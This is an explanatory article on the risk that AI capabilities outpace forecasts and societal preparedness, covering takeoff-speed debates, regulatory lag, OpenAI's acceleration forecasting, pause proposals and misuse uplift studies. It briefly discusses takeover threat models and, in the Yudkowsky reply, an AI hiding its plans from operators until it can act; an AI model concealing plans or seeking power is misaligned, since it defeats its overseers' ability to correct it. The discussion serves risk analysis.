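# Analysing the risk that AI progress outruns expectations and preparedness

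## What it means for AI progress to outrun expectations and preparedness

Rapid-progress risk is the chance of serious harm because artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities arrive sooner than people expected or before governments, companies and the public are ready to deal with them. Writers on AI have discussed versions of this worry since the 1960s, but they have no settled way of assessing it. They do have working methods for assessing some other dangers, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to plan an attack.

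The UK government's *Frontier AI*, written ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, said that recent progress had surprised forecasters and machine learning experts. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) The paper also noted that AI had fallen short of predictions in some areas, and that people had often announced breakthroughs that never came. Forecasters were still revising their predicted dates in 2025 and 2026.

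### Two gaps

The definition covers two gaps. The forecasting gap is the time between when people expected a capability and when it arrived. The preparedness gap is the difference between the defences, laws, skills and institutions that society needs for the capability and those it has when the capability arrives. People often confuse the two because a surprise usually catches them unprepared, but a hypothetical timeline shows how they differ.

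Suppose forecasters expect that by 2030 AI systems will be able to break into the software that runs water and power networks, but the capability arrives in 2027. Defending against it requires rewriting the weak software and retraining the staff, which takes three years. Operators who began in 2024 finish in 2027 and are never exposed, even though the forecast was wrong by three years. Operators who began in 2026 finish in 2029 and are exposed for two years. Those who waited for the capability to appear finish in 2030 and are exposed for three.

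If everyone correctly expects the capability to arrive in 2030 but nobody acts before it does, work to secure the networks starts that year and ends in 2033. The networks are then open to attack for three years, as long as in the worst case where the capability arrives by surprise.

| Case | Expected | Arrives | Work begins | Defence ready | Exposed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival, early start | 2030 | 2027 | 2024 | 2027 | None |
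| Early arrival, late start | 2030 | 2027 | 2026 | 2029 | 2 years |
| Early arrival, start on arrival | 2030 | 2027 | 2027 | 2030 | 3 years |
| Correct forecast, nobody acts before arrival | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| Correct forecast, work timed to it | 2030 | 2030 | 2027 | 2030 | None |

If A is the year of arrival, S the year in which work starts and B the number of years it takes to build the defence, the exposed period is S + B − A, or zero if that sum is negative. The forecast date, F, affects the exposed period only through its influence on S. If operators trust the forecast and plan to finish just in time, they start in year F − B, and the exposed period becomes F − A, which is the forecasting error. In the example, they would start in 2027 and be exposed for three years. Starting m years earlier would cut the exposure by up to m years, but if the forecast proved right,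 the operators would have paid for a defence that stood idle for m years.

Real cases are messier, because a capability seldom arrives on a single day and a partial defence may stop some attacks. AI may also make B shorter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making very capable AI safe, proposes using AI systems to patch critical infrastructure quickly. The length of the exposure also doesn't measure the harm, since even three years of exposure do no harm if nobody attacks.

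### Why preparation starts late

The safe start in 2024 assumes that somebody knew then which defence to build. In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that such knowledge usually comes too late. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee its social effects well enough to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, firms and households depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, now generally known as the Collingridge dilemma.

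Collingridge did not expect better prediction to solve the dilemma. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) complains that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect most of his remedies. The neglected remedies include keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that still work tolerably after a mistake, preventing a technology from becoming too entrenched, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. The remedy that scholars do take up is corrigibility, meaning that people can still correct a decision once it turns out to be wrong. Most of this advice addresses the preparedness gap, because it accepts that forecasts will fail and tries to limit the harm when they do.

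Societies have managed to control some technologies, even though the dilemma, taken literally, would make control of any technology hopeless. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews about forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation in terms of two requirements, knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it. Regulators have coped where at least one of these was strong. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators cut exhaust emissions, but regulators caught up because they understood the pollutants. Nuclear plants and airliners can fail in ways too complex to calculate fully, but a limited number of expert organisations run them and have built in many layers of precaution. When biologists began recombining DNA in the 1970s, nobody knew how dangerous it was, and researchers paused the work while they assessed the risk.

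In 2016, Parson put AI among what he called weakly defined technologies, the group hardest to regulate. One name covers many activities with different risks, so rules tend to catch too much or too little, and developers can avoid them with small changes. Regulation has since become easier in one respect, because a small number of companies now build the most capable models, which makes AI development look a little more like the nuclear industry. The resemblance weakens when a company releases a model for anyone to download. Participants at Bletchley Park pointed out that nobody can withdraw such a model afterwards, according to the roundtable summaries of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

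Parson counts late regulation as a success only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly before regulators catch up. He notes that people who want controls often fail in their first attempt or two and succeed later, as the activity grows and evidence accumulates. Rapid progress threatens this pattern. If a technology changes substantially within a year, there are fewer chances to try again before the stakes are high, and the period in which its effects are visible but still easy to correct may be very short. Shah and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma", in which researchers have to prepare safeguards against the most severe harms before they have clear evidence of the capabilities that would make those safeguards necessary.

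Even people who know what they want to do may be unable to do it quickly. The "pacing problem" is the tendency of technology to change faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can respond, which leaves some activities under obsolete rules and others under none. It overlaps with the Collingridge dilemma but is distinct from it, since a parliament with perfect foresight might still need years to pass a bill, and one that could legislate overnight would still not know what effects to legislate for. In the timeline, ignorance of the effects delays S and slow procedure lengthens B.

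The European Union's AI Act shows how large B can be. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated 2026), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021 and sorted AI uses into levels of risk. The Council and the Parliament later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, the most important class, which includes OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The EU published the Act in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, seven years after the proposal. That is more than twice the building time in the invented example.

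Speed was not the only problem with the EU AI Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, bought Brussels time but left these problems largely unfixed. Measuring preparedness by counting laws misses such disputes over whether a given law makes society readier at all.

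One response to the pacing problem is to use faster forms of governance. Marchant's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* defends soft law, meaning standards, codes of conduct and guidelines that set expectations without the force of legislation. He concedes that soft law is far from perfect but recommends it as the least bad form of governance available. The other response, which people now confusingly also call "pacing", is to deliberately slow capability gains so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

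### Where rapid progress fits among the risks of AI

So far the harm itself has been a placeholder. Shah and colleagues sort the ways in which AI could cause severe harm into four areas, chosen because each calls for different countermeasures:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has the AI system cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.
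- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover anything in the system or its training that could in principle have predicted the bad output.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
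- **Structural risks:** harm comes out of the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

They add that the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". Rapid progress is not among them, and the closest is structural risk. For example, when several companies race one another, each may act sensibly from its own point of view while together they move faster than any of them would like. But in their fuller definition, Shah and colleagues restrict structural risks to harms whose causes stretch over so long a period that in principle there is plenty of time to counteract them. Rapid-progress risk consists of a shortage of time, so this definition excludes it.

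They address speed separately, in their background assumptions. They think it plausible that AI systems will automate AI research, that the resulting systems will do still more research, and that this loop could leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems. They also assume "approximate continuity", which means that general capabilities do not leap when the inputs (computing power, data and research effort) grow gradually. This assumption does not limit how fast capabilities grow in calendar time, because the inputs themselves could grow quickly. If automated researchers supply ten years' worth of research effort in one year, capabilities could increase with research effort as expected and still arrive nine years early.

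Their plan responds by having AI speed up safety research at the same time. They expect AI to help both kinds of research at similar rates in the near term, since both involve tasks such as running experiments and creating datasets, but they say it is hard to predict whether that balance will last. They also set some risks aside because they expect researchers to see them coming in time, which depends on safety work accelerating too. Faster safety research does little for preparation outside the laboratory, where a retraining programme or a new regulator may take as long as before.

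Faster progress can increase the risk in all four areas. To leave time for safeguards against misuse, some developers test for dangerous capabilities a set number of months ahead of the danger point, Shah and colleagues report. If that margin is six months and the safeguards take six months to build, a doubling in the speed of progress would bring the model to the danger point after three months, three months before the safeguards are ready. Misalignment becomes harder to catch because systems are harder to supervise as their abilities surpass those of their supervisors. One of the main remedies for mistakes is to deploy a system in stages, starting with low-stakes uses, but a developer in a hurry may skip stages. Structural risks often call for new norms or institutions, which are slow to build.

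Analysts have disagreed about whether this makes speed a risk in its own right. The organisers at Bletchley Park treated it as one by giving unpredictable advances a separate roundtable, alongside those on misuse, loss of control and the integration of AI into society. Participants there thought further surprises very likely as investment grew. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also listed unexpected capabilities as a separate risk, but noted that unpredictable development is difficult to measure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and classes unpredictability and racing as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of harm more likely and more severe.

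The second treatment fits the timeline better. When the capability arrives early and the water supply fails, an attacker has still caused the damage and a missing defence has allowed it. An analyst who had already estimated the risk of such attacks and then added "rapid progress" as a separate item would count the same disaster twice. Leaving speed out is no better, because the original estimate would then rest on an unstated assumption about pace. The consistent approach is to estimate each of the other risks several times, for slower and faster progress. There is a precedent for stretching the categories in this way. In the 2019 GovAI essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that dividing risks into misuse and accidents left no good place for AI's destabilising effects on nuclear deterrence. Shah and colleagues cite the essay in their account of structural risks.

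All this complicates quantifying the risk from rapid progress. Analysts of misuse begin with a threat model, which traces the specific steps by which an actor could cause a specific harm, and ask how much an AI model adds to what the actor could already do. With rapid progress, no single actor starts the chain, and some of the relevant quantities depend on people's decisions. Experts can try to estimate B, but S is the year in which somebody chooses to begin, and A depends partly on how hard developers choose to push. People also disagree about how much exposure is worth accepting. Shah and colleagues, who expect AI to bring large gains in health, education and living standards, hold that any decision to forgo such benefits needs significant evidence behind it. Others would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go faster. It is unclear whether analysts can estimate this risk as they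 estimate misuse, or whether every estimate already depends on choices about what to value and how to develop AI.

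## 1965 to 2023: arguments about takeoff speed and the first attempt to forecast acceleration risk

For most of the subject's history, writers treated the pace of AI as something to predict. They argued mainly about takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts, not when it begins. A takeoff could begin in 2100 and last a week, or begin in 2030 and last twenty years.

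### Good's intelligence explosion

The case for a very short takeoff goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined it as a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century.

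He was wrong about the date. His argument that better machines would design still better ones also doesn't show that progress would be explosive, because it doesn't specify how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes two years. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of them fits into four years. If each takes twice as long, because designers find the easy improvements first, ten redesigns take about two thousand years.

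Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already warned that handing science over to machines might end in utopia or in human extermination. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good wanted the machine soon, but with its aims already right, and his 1965 passage includes a similar condition: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it. People often drop this condition when they quote the passage, but Vinge keeps it in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

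### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. They used "foom" to mean an AI improving itself very quickly.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would put each gain back into the ability that produced it. Earlier processes had left that ability mostly fixed. Natural selection produced ever more complex animals but hardly ever improved natural selection itself, and scientists built better tools with the same brains. He illustrated the effect with a simple model in which computers reach a speed of e^y after y years of research. If the researchers are software running on those computers, they do more research per calendar year as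 the machines speed up. Then dy/dt = e^y, where t is calendar time, which gives y = −ln(C − t) and a speed of 1/(C − t). The speed goes to infinity at date C. Yudkowsky did not expect infinite speed, only growth along this curve for as long as the ordinary exponential trend would have lasted.

Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that anyone can derive growth to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out diminishing returns and everything else. In reality, in his view, dozens of factors develop together, including several such loops, and the usual result is plain exponential growth. He counted only three occasions on which growth had jumped to a lastingly higher rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He also used the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that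 would help it build better tools. The team was brilliant and far ahead of its time, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed as much about concentration as about speed. Yudkowsky pictured a small team's AI pulling ahead of the rest of the world, because programs built on different designs cannot easily trade improvements. Hanson thought that AI developers would share standards and content, so the whole sector might grow very fast without any one project pulling far ahead. He estimated that even twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it only about a millionfold, while taking over the world would require more than twenty orders of magnitude.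 Yudkowsky disputed that figure. He expected that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before mastering nanotechnology.

Even Hanson thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition, lasting several years, to economic growth 100 to 1,000 times faster. Starting from a doubling time of sixteen years, the figure Yudkowsky used, the world economy would then double every six days to two months. According to a summary in the book, Hanson put the probability of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

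Yudkowsky and Hanson drew opposite conclusions about preparation. Yudkowsky wrote that "You can't count on warning, or time to react", and compared the danger to a sphere of plutonium whose neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. He concluded that safety had to be designed into the first such AI, and that testing could not guarantee it. Hanson relied on existing institutions. Developers would have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm, and they or their insurers would test for dangers and slow development where necessary.

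When Yudkowsky allowed that a takeoff might last two years, Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. So how long people have to respond depends on what developers disclose as well as on how fast their systems improve.

AI development has differed from both pictures. The leading models have come from large companies with enormous computing budgets, whereas Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be digital copies of human brains, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying.

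### Christiano's test

The essay names Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* made the disagreement testable by defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At the usual rate of about 3 percent, doubling takes more than twenty years.

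Christiano argued that a somewhat worse version of any technology is easier to build and so usually comes earlier, and that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as large an effect as a better one. He thought this reasoning had a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the largest exception. The best argument against him was the jump from chimpanzees to humans, who have had a much larger effect on the world despite having similar brains. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technological usefulness, whereas AI developers work on usefulness all the time, so they should pick up the intermediate gains that evolution missed.

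In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, weaker systems transform the economy before superhuman AI exists, so AI has large effects earlier than in a fast takeoff. By the time governments faced the most dangerous systems, they would have some experience of powerful AI, and the world would already be in upheaval. They would also have little time, because four years is less than the seven between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and its full effect. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

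Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that he doubted world output would show the danger, because regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI systems out of much of the economy until a far stronger one acted. He also argued that smooth progress in ability can produce sudden changes in behaviour. For example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of its plans from its operators has a reason to wait, and to act once it can hide all of them. He added that even a visible warning might achieve little, citing Covid, which arrived in fairly predictable waves and still did not lead governments to take the measures he thought obvious.

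The central question is whether AI will become economically useful well before it becomes dangerous, and Christiano's test can settle that only late. A year of 19 percent growth would be striking evidence for his view, but ordinary growth is consistent with both a slow takeoff that has not begun and a fast one that has no visible economic effect beforehand.

### A forecast that could be scored

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked for predictions that people could check within a year. In 2021 his group commissioned forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to estimate the best score that any AI system would reach on four standard tests by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters gave probability distributions, which show how surprised they should be by a given result. The tests included MATH, a set of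 competition mathematics problems on which the best score at the start was 6.9 percent, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, including law and medicine.

Steinhardt reported the first results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters had predicted a score of 12.7 percent on MATH, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. They had not expected scores to reach 52 percent until 2025, so progress on MATH was almost three years ahead of their forecast. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1 percent, and the actual score was 67.5 percent. Progress was slightly faster than predicted on a video recognition test and slower than predicted on a robustness test, which measures whether an image classifier still works on images altered to fool it.

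Steinhardt concluded that capabilities were advancing faster than expected while a property relevant to safety was advancing more slowly, which he found worrying. The forecasters' predictions for 2022 had been more aggressive than his own, even though he believed that he expected faster progress than most researchers in the field.

Four tests over one year are weak evidence about forecasting in general. The MATH score came from a single Google model, Minerva, published in the last days before the deadline, so the forecasts would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been slightly earlier. Still, the result showed that people with money at stake could miss a change of this size one year ahead, and takeoff forecasts cover much longer periods.

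### Pace as a choice

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent feasible technologies with large commercial potential from being developed. But he thought people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. He called this differential technological development. In biology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

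Bostrom's treatment of AI shows that the principle need not favour delay. He wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology because it could help build defences against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, so it was better to face them first and have its help with the other dangers.

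The principle requires people to know in advance which technologies will reduce danger and which will increase it, but Collingridge had argued that such knowledge comes late. AI research is particularly hard to sort this way. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful model.

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be fast or slow. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. They also thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely, because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", computing power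 that exists but that nobody yet uses to train advanced AI. If developers wait while chips improve, whoever starts later can scale up very suddenly.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, written by outsiders, sets out the reasoning in more detail. The argument rests on the premises that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer, that it is more likely if AGI comes soon, and that developers can get through it safely. The most contentious premise is that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it, because safety researchers can then study systems that resemble the dangerous ones instead of guessing about them. If so, it makes sense to give up some time before the takeoff to gain more during it.

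Published rates of progress give an idea of how large an overhang might be. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) reported that AI chips had been getting 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. If both trends continued through a three-year halt in large training runs, the same budget would then buy about 43 times as much effective computing power (1.4³ × 2.5³). The factor would be only 2.7 if algorithms stopped improving during the halt, which could happen because researchers learn to improve them by training large models.

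A similar objection is that successful AI products attract investment in chip factories and data centres, so starting early may enlarge the stock of computing power as well as using it up. This objection became stronger in February 2024, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. An early start also does nothing to prevent the feedback that worried Yudkowsky, in which an AI improves its own design on the hardware it already has. And it helps safety researchers more than lawmakers. Researchers gain from having a real system to study, but if a law or a new regulator takes five years to set up whatever happens, bringing the capability forward by a year adds a year of exposure to its risks without that protection.

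### The GPT-4 acceleration forecast

A few weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and disclosed that it had tried to forecast how the release would affect the pace of AI. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a safety assessment that covers twelve areas of risk. Most are familiar, such as false statements, privacy and weapons, but one is acceleration. OpenAI defined "acceleration risk" as the risk that racing lowers safety standards, bad norms spread, and AI timelines shorten, each of which increases the danger to society.

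The definition concerns how other organisations behave. A rival might see GPT-4 succeed and cut short its own safety tests, or a company might copy a careless way of releasing models. Investors might pay for a larger training run than they otherwise would. None of this requires anyone to misuse GPT-4, so testing the model could not have revealed these risks.

OpenAI therefore recruited expert forecasters, chosen for their numerical track records in forecasting competitions rather than their knowledge of AI. It asked them how changing features of the release, such as its timing, communication strategy and method of commercialisation, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including a further six-month delay and a quieter launch than that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

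OpenAI rejected the further six-month delay without giving a reason, and released GPT-4 to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 14 March 2023. Microsoft had by then been running a version of it in the Bing search engine for about five weeks. OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly because of concern about acceleration. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022 and would have needed testing anyway, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of that period was a deliberate delay.

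OpenAI said its recent launches had taught it that a quiet communication strategy does little to limit acceleration when a new capability is easy for people to try. It gave no example, but it had launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a modest research preview, and the public had publicized it. OpenAI did withhold GPT-4's size, training data and computing budget, citing both competition and safety.

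A separate evaluation of international stability concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by increasing demand there for competing products. OpenAI also listed conditions that can intensify acceleration: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, unwritten know-how passed between scientists, and existing export control agreements. Delaying a model's release does not remove any of these conditions.

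The most serious gap in what OpenAI published is the lack of indicators and numbers. Useful indicators might have been the date a rival released a comparable model, or the amount companies spent on training over the next year. Without such figures, nobody can weigh the benefit of a six-month delay against its drawbacks, or tell whether the forecasters expected it to slow the field by five months or by a week.

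Even full publication would not have let anyone score the forecasts, because they compared different versions of the future, such as rivals' spending if OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March and their spending if it launched in September. Only the March launch happened, so nobody can observe the other figure. On the day of the launch, Anthropic released Claude and Google announced outside access to PaLM. Both companies must have prepared these releases beforehand, so an observer could easily blame GPT-4 for moves already under way. A good record in forecasting competitions, where events settle each question, is weak evidence of skill at judging effects that nobody can observe.

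The exercise also did not connect acceleration to harm. Lower safety standards and earlier capabilities can do different amounts of damage, and a given delay might affect one without the other. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and wrote that it was working on more reliable estimates. Still, it had asked how its own decision would affect the field's pace, while Steinhardt's forecasters and most writers on takeoff had tried to predict that pace as outsiders.

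### Calls to act before forecasts agreed

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

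The signatories complained that developers could not understand or reliably control the systems they were already building, so they did not need to agree on when AGI would arrive. They also cited Altman's February essay, where he wrote that the leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power for new models, and replied that this point had come.

Supporters of the overhang argument could object that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause and that training would then jump ahead. At the rates Bengio and colleagues reported, the surplus after six months would be less than a factor of two, so the objection is much stronger against a pause of several years. But a short pause also achieves less, removing at most half a year of exposure unless people use it to begin preparations they would otherwise have put off. Yudkowsky declined to sign for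 a related reason, writing in *Time* that the letter asked for too little. No leading developer paused.

In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty others published *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which *Science* printed in revised form the following May. In the revised version, they acknowledged that nobody knows how long the capabilities AI still lacks will take to develop, but argued that people must take seriously the possibility that AI would outperform humans across many critical domains within that decade or the next. They judged that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and wanted large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on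 safety and ethical use.

They dealt with the disagreement over dates by writing rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. Strict requirements apply early if progress is fast and relax if it slows. Legislators who expect AGI in 2030 and those who expect it in 2070 can vote for the same law, since each group believes it will apply at the right time. Bengio and colleagues made a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. A developer can more easily show that a system with limited abilities is safe, so people who expect little from AI have little reason to oppose requiring safety cases.

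Rules that take effect automatically at a capability milestone require a reliable measurement of capability instead of a forecast of the date. Bengio and colleagues conceded that existing tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they asked for large safety margins. Those margins also have to allow time to build safeguards. To set the milestone early enough, legislators still need to estimate how fast AI will move from the milestone to the danger, a question the takeoff debate had failed to settle. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to build some capacities without waiting for any milestone, including the ability to license and halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

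## How misuse risk came to be analysed, and why the method fits rapid progress poorly

Analysts of misuse could start work without knowing how fast AI would improve, because they asked how much a particular model adds to what attackers can already do. They took their method from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The worst nuclear accidents were too rare to estimate their probability from past cases, so the study's engineers broke such an accident down into smaller failures and human errors, estimated the probability of each, and combined the results. Computer security specialists later did much the same for attacks, estimating how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much each success costs.

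### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied this thinking to AI models that anyone can download. People were then arguing about whether developers should release such models at all. Some researchers had shown that these models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues thought the two sides were talking past each other because they were answering different parts of the question. They proposed that analysts estimate marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what was already possible without it, in six steps. One of their examples was the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

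1. Threat identification: the analyst states who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. Here, lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit.
2. Existing risk: the analyst describes the danger without the new models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Existing defences: companies protect their systems in layers, run the same tools on their own software, and pay outsiders who report flaws.
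4. Evidence of marginal risk: in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for this purpose.
5. Ease of defence against the new risk: defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the conclusion holds only if defenders keep their access to the best tools, invest in using them, and do not lose ground dramatically as models improve.

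Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. They reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images altered without the subject's consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but open image models can run on a phone and let non-experts make them of specific people. The researchers also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. They judged those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the danger, but did not call them wrong.

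Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the framework has limits. It provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its marginal risk, or to account for the downsides of not releasing it. It covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of. It can also show that developers and online platforms need to act together, but it gives them no reason to do so.

### A worked estimate

The six steps do not amount to a formula, but an analyst can use them to fill one in:

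added yearly harm = attempts × rise in success rate × harm per success × share not blocked

Suppose criminals make 100 serious attempts a year to shut down hospitals' computer systems, and 1 percent of the attempts succeed. A new AI model raises the success rate to 1.5 percent. Each success costs $200 million, and new defences block 60 percent of the additional successes. The added harm is 100 × 0.005 × $200 million × 0.4, or $40 million a year. Without the model, the attacks cost $200 million a year, so the model increases the annual harm by a fifth.

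The formula is easy to misuse. It holds the number of attempts fixed, but an easier crime may attract more criminals. If attempts rise to 150, then 2.25 of them succeed each year instead of one, and the added harm after blocking is $100 million. The formula can also mislead if a developer compares each new model only with the one before it. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the success rate adds $8 million a year, which may look tolerable, but ten such releases add $80 million a year.

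### Uplift trials

The rise in the success rate is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to look for it: automated tests, "red-teaming" by experts who probe the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they do not show what a person could do with the model's answers. Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. To measure it, researchers randomly give AI to some participants and not to others, then compare how they do.

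*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted, without instruction, tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had ordinary internet access, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had no AI models. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the judges did not know who had used AI.

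Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). That difference could easily be chance. But AI did seem to help with parts of the work, since 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked were reached by a larger share of the AI group. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the estimate for hospital attacks were equally uncertain, the success rate with AI could be as high as 2.62 percent, and the added harm could be anything from nothing to about $130 million a year.

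Other trials have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates studies from 2023 to 2026, several of which found no significant uplift while others found that performance at least doubled. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) These results are compatible because the studies used different tasks, people and models. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as the main label for such studies because the word doesn't specify a study's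 design or exactly what it estimates. An analyst still has to decide which study's conditions are closest to those of a real attacker.

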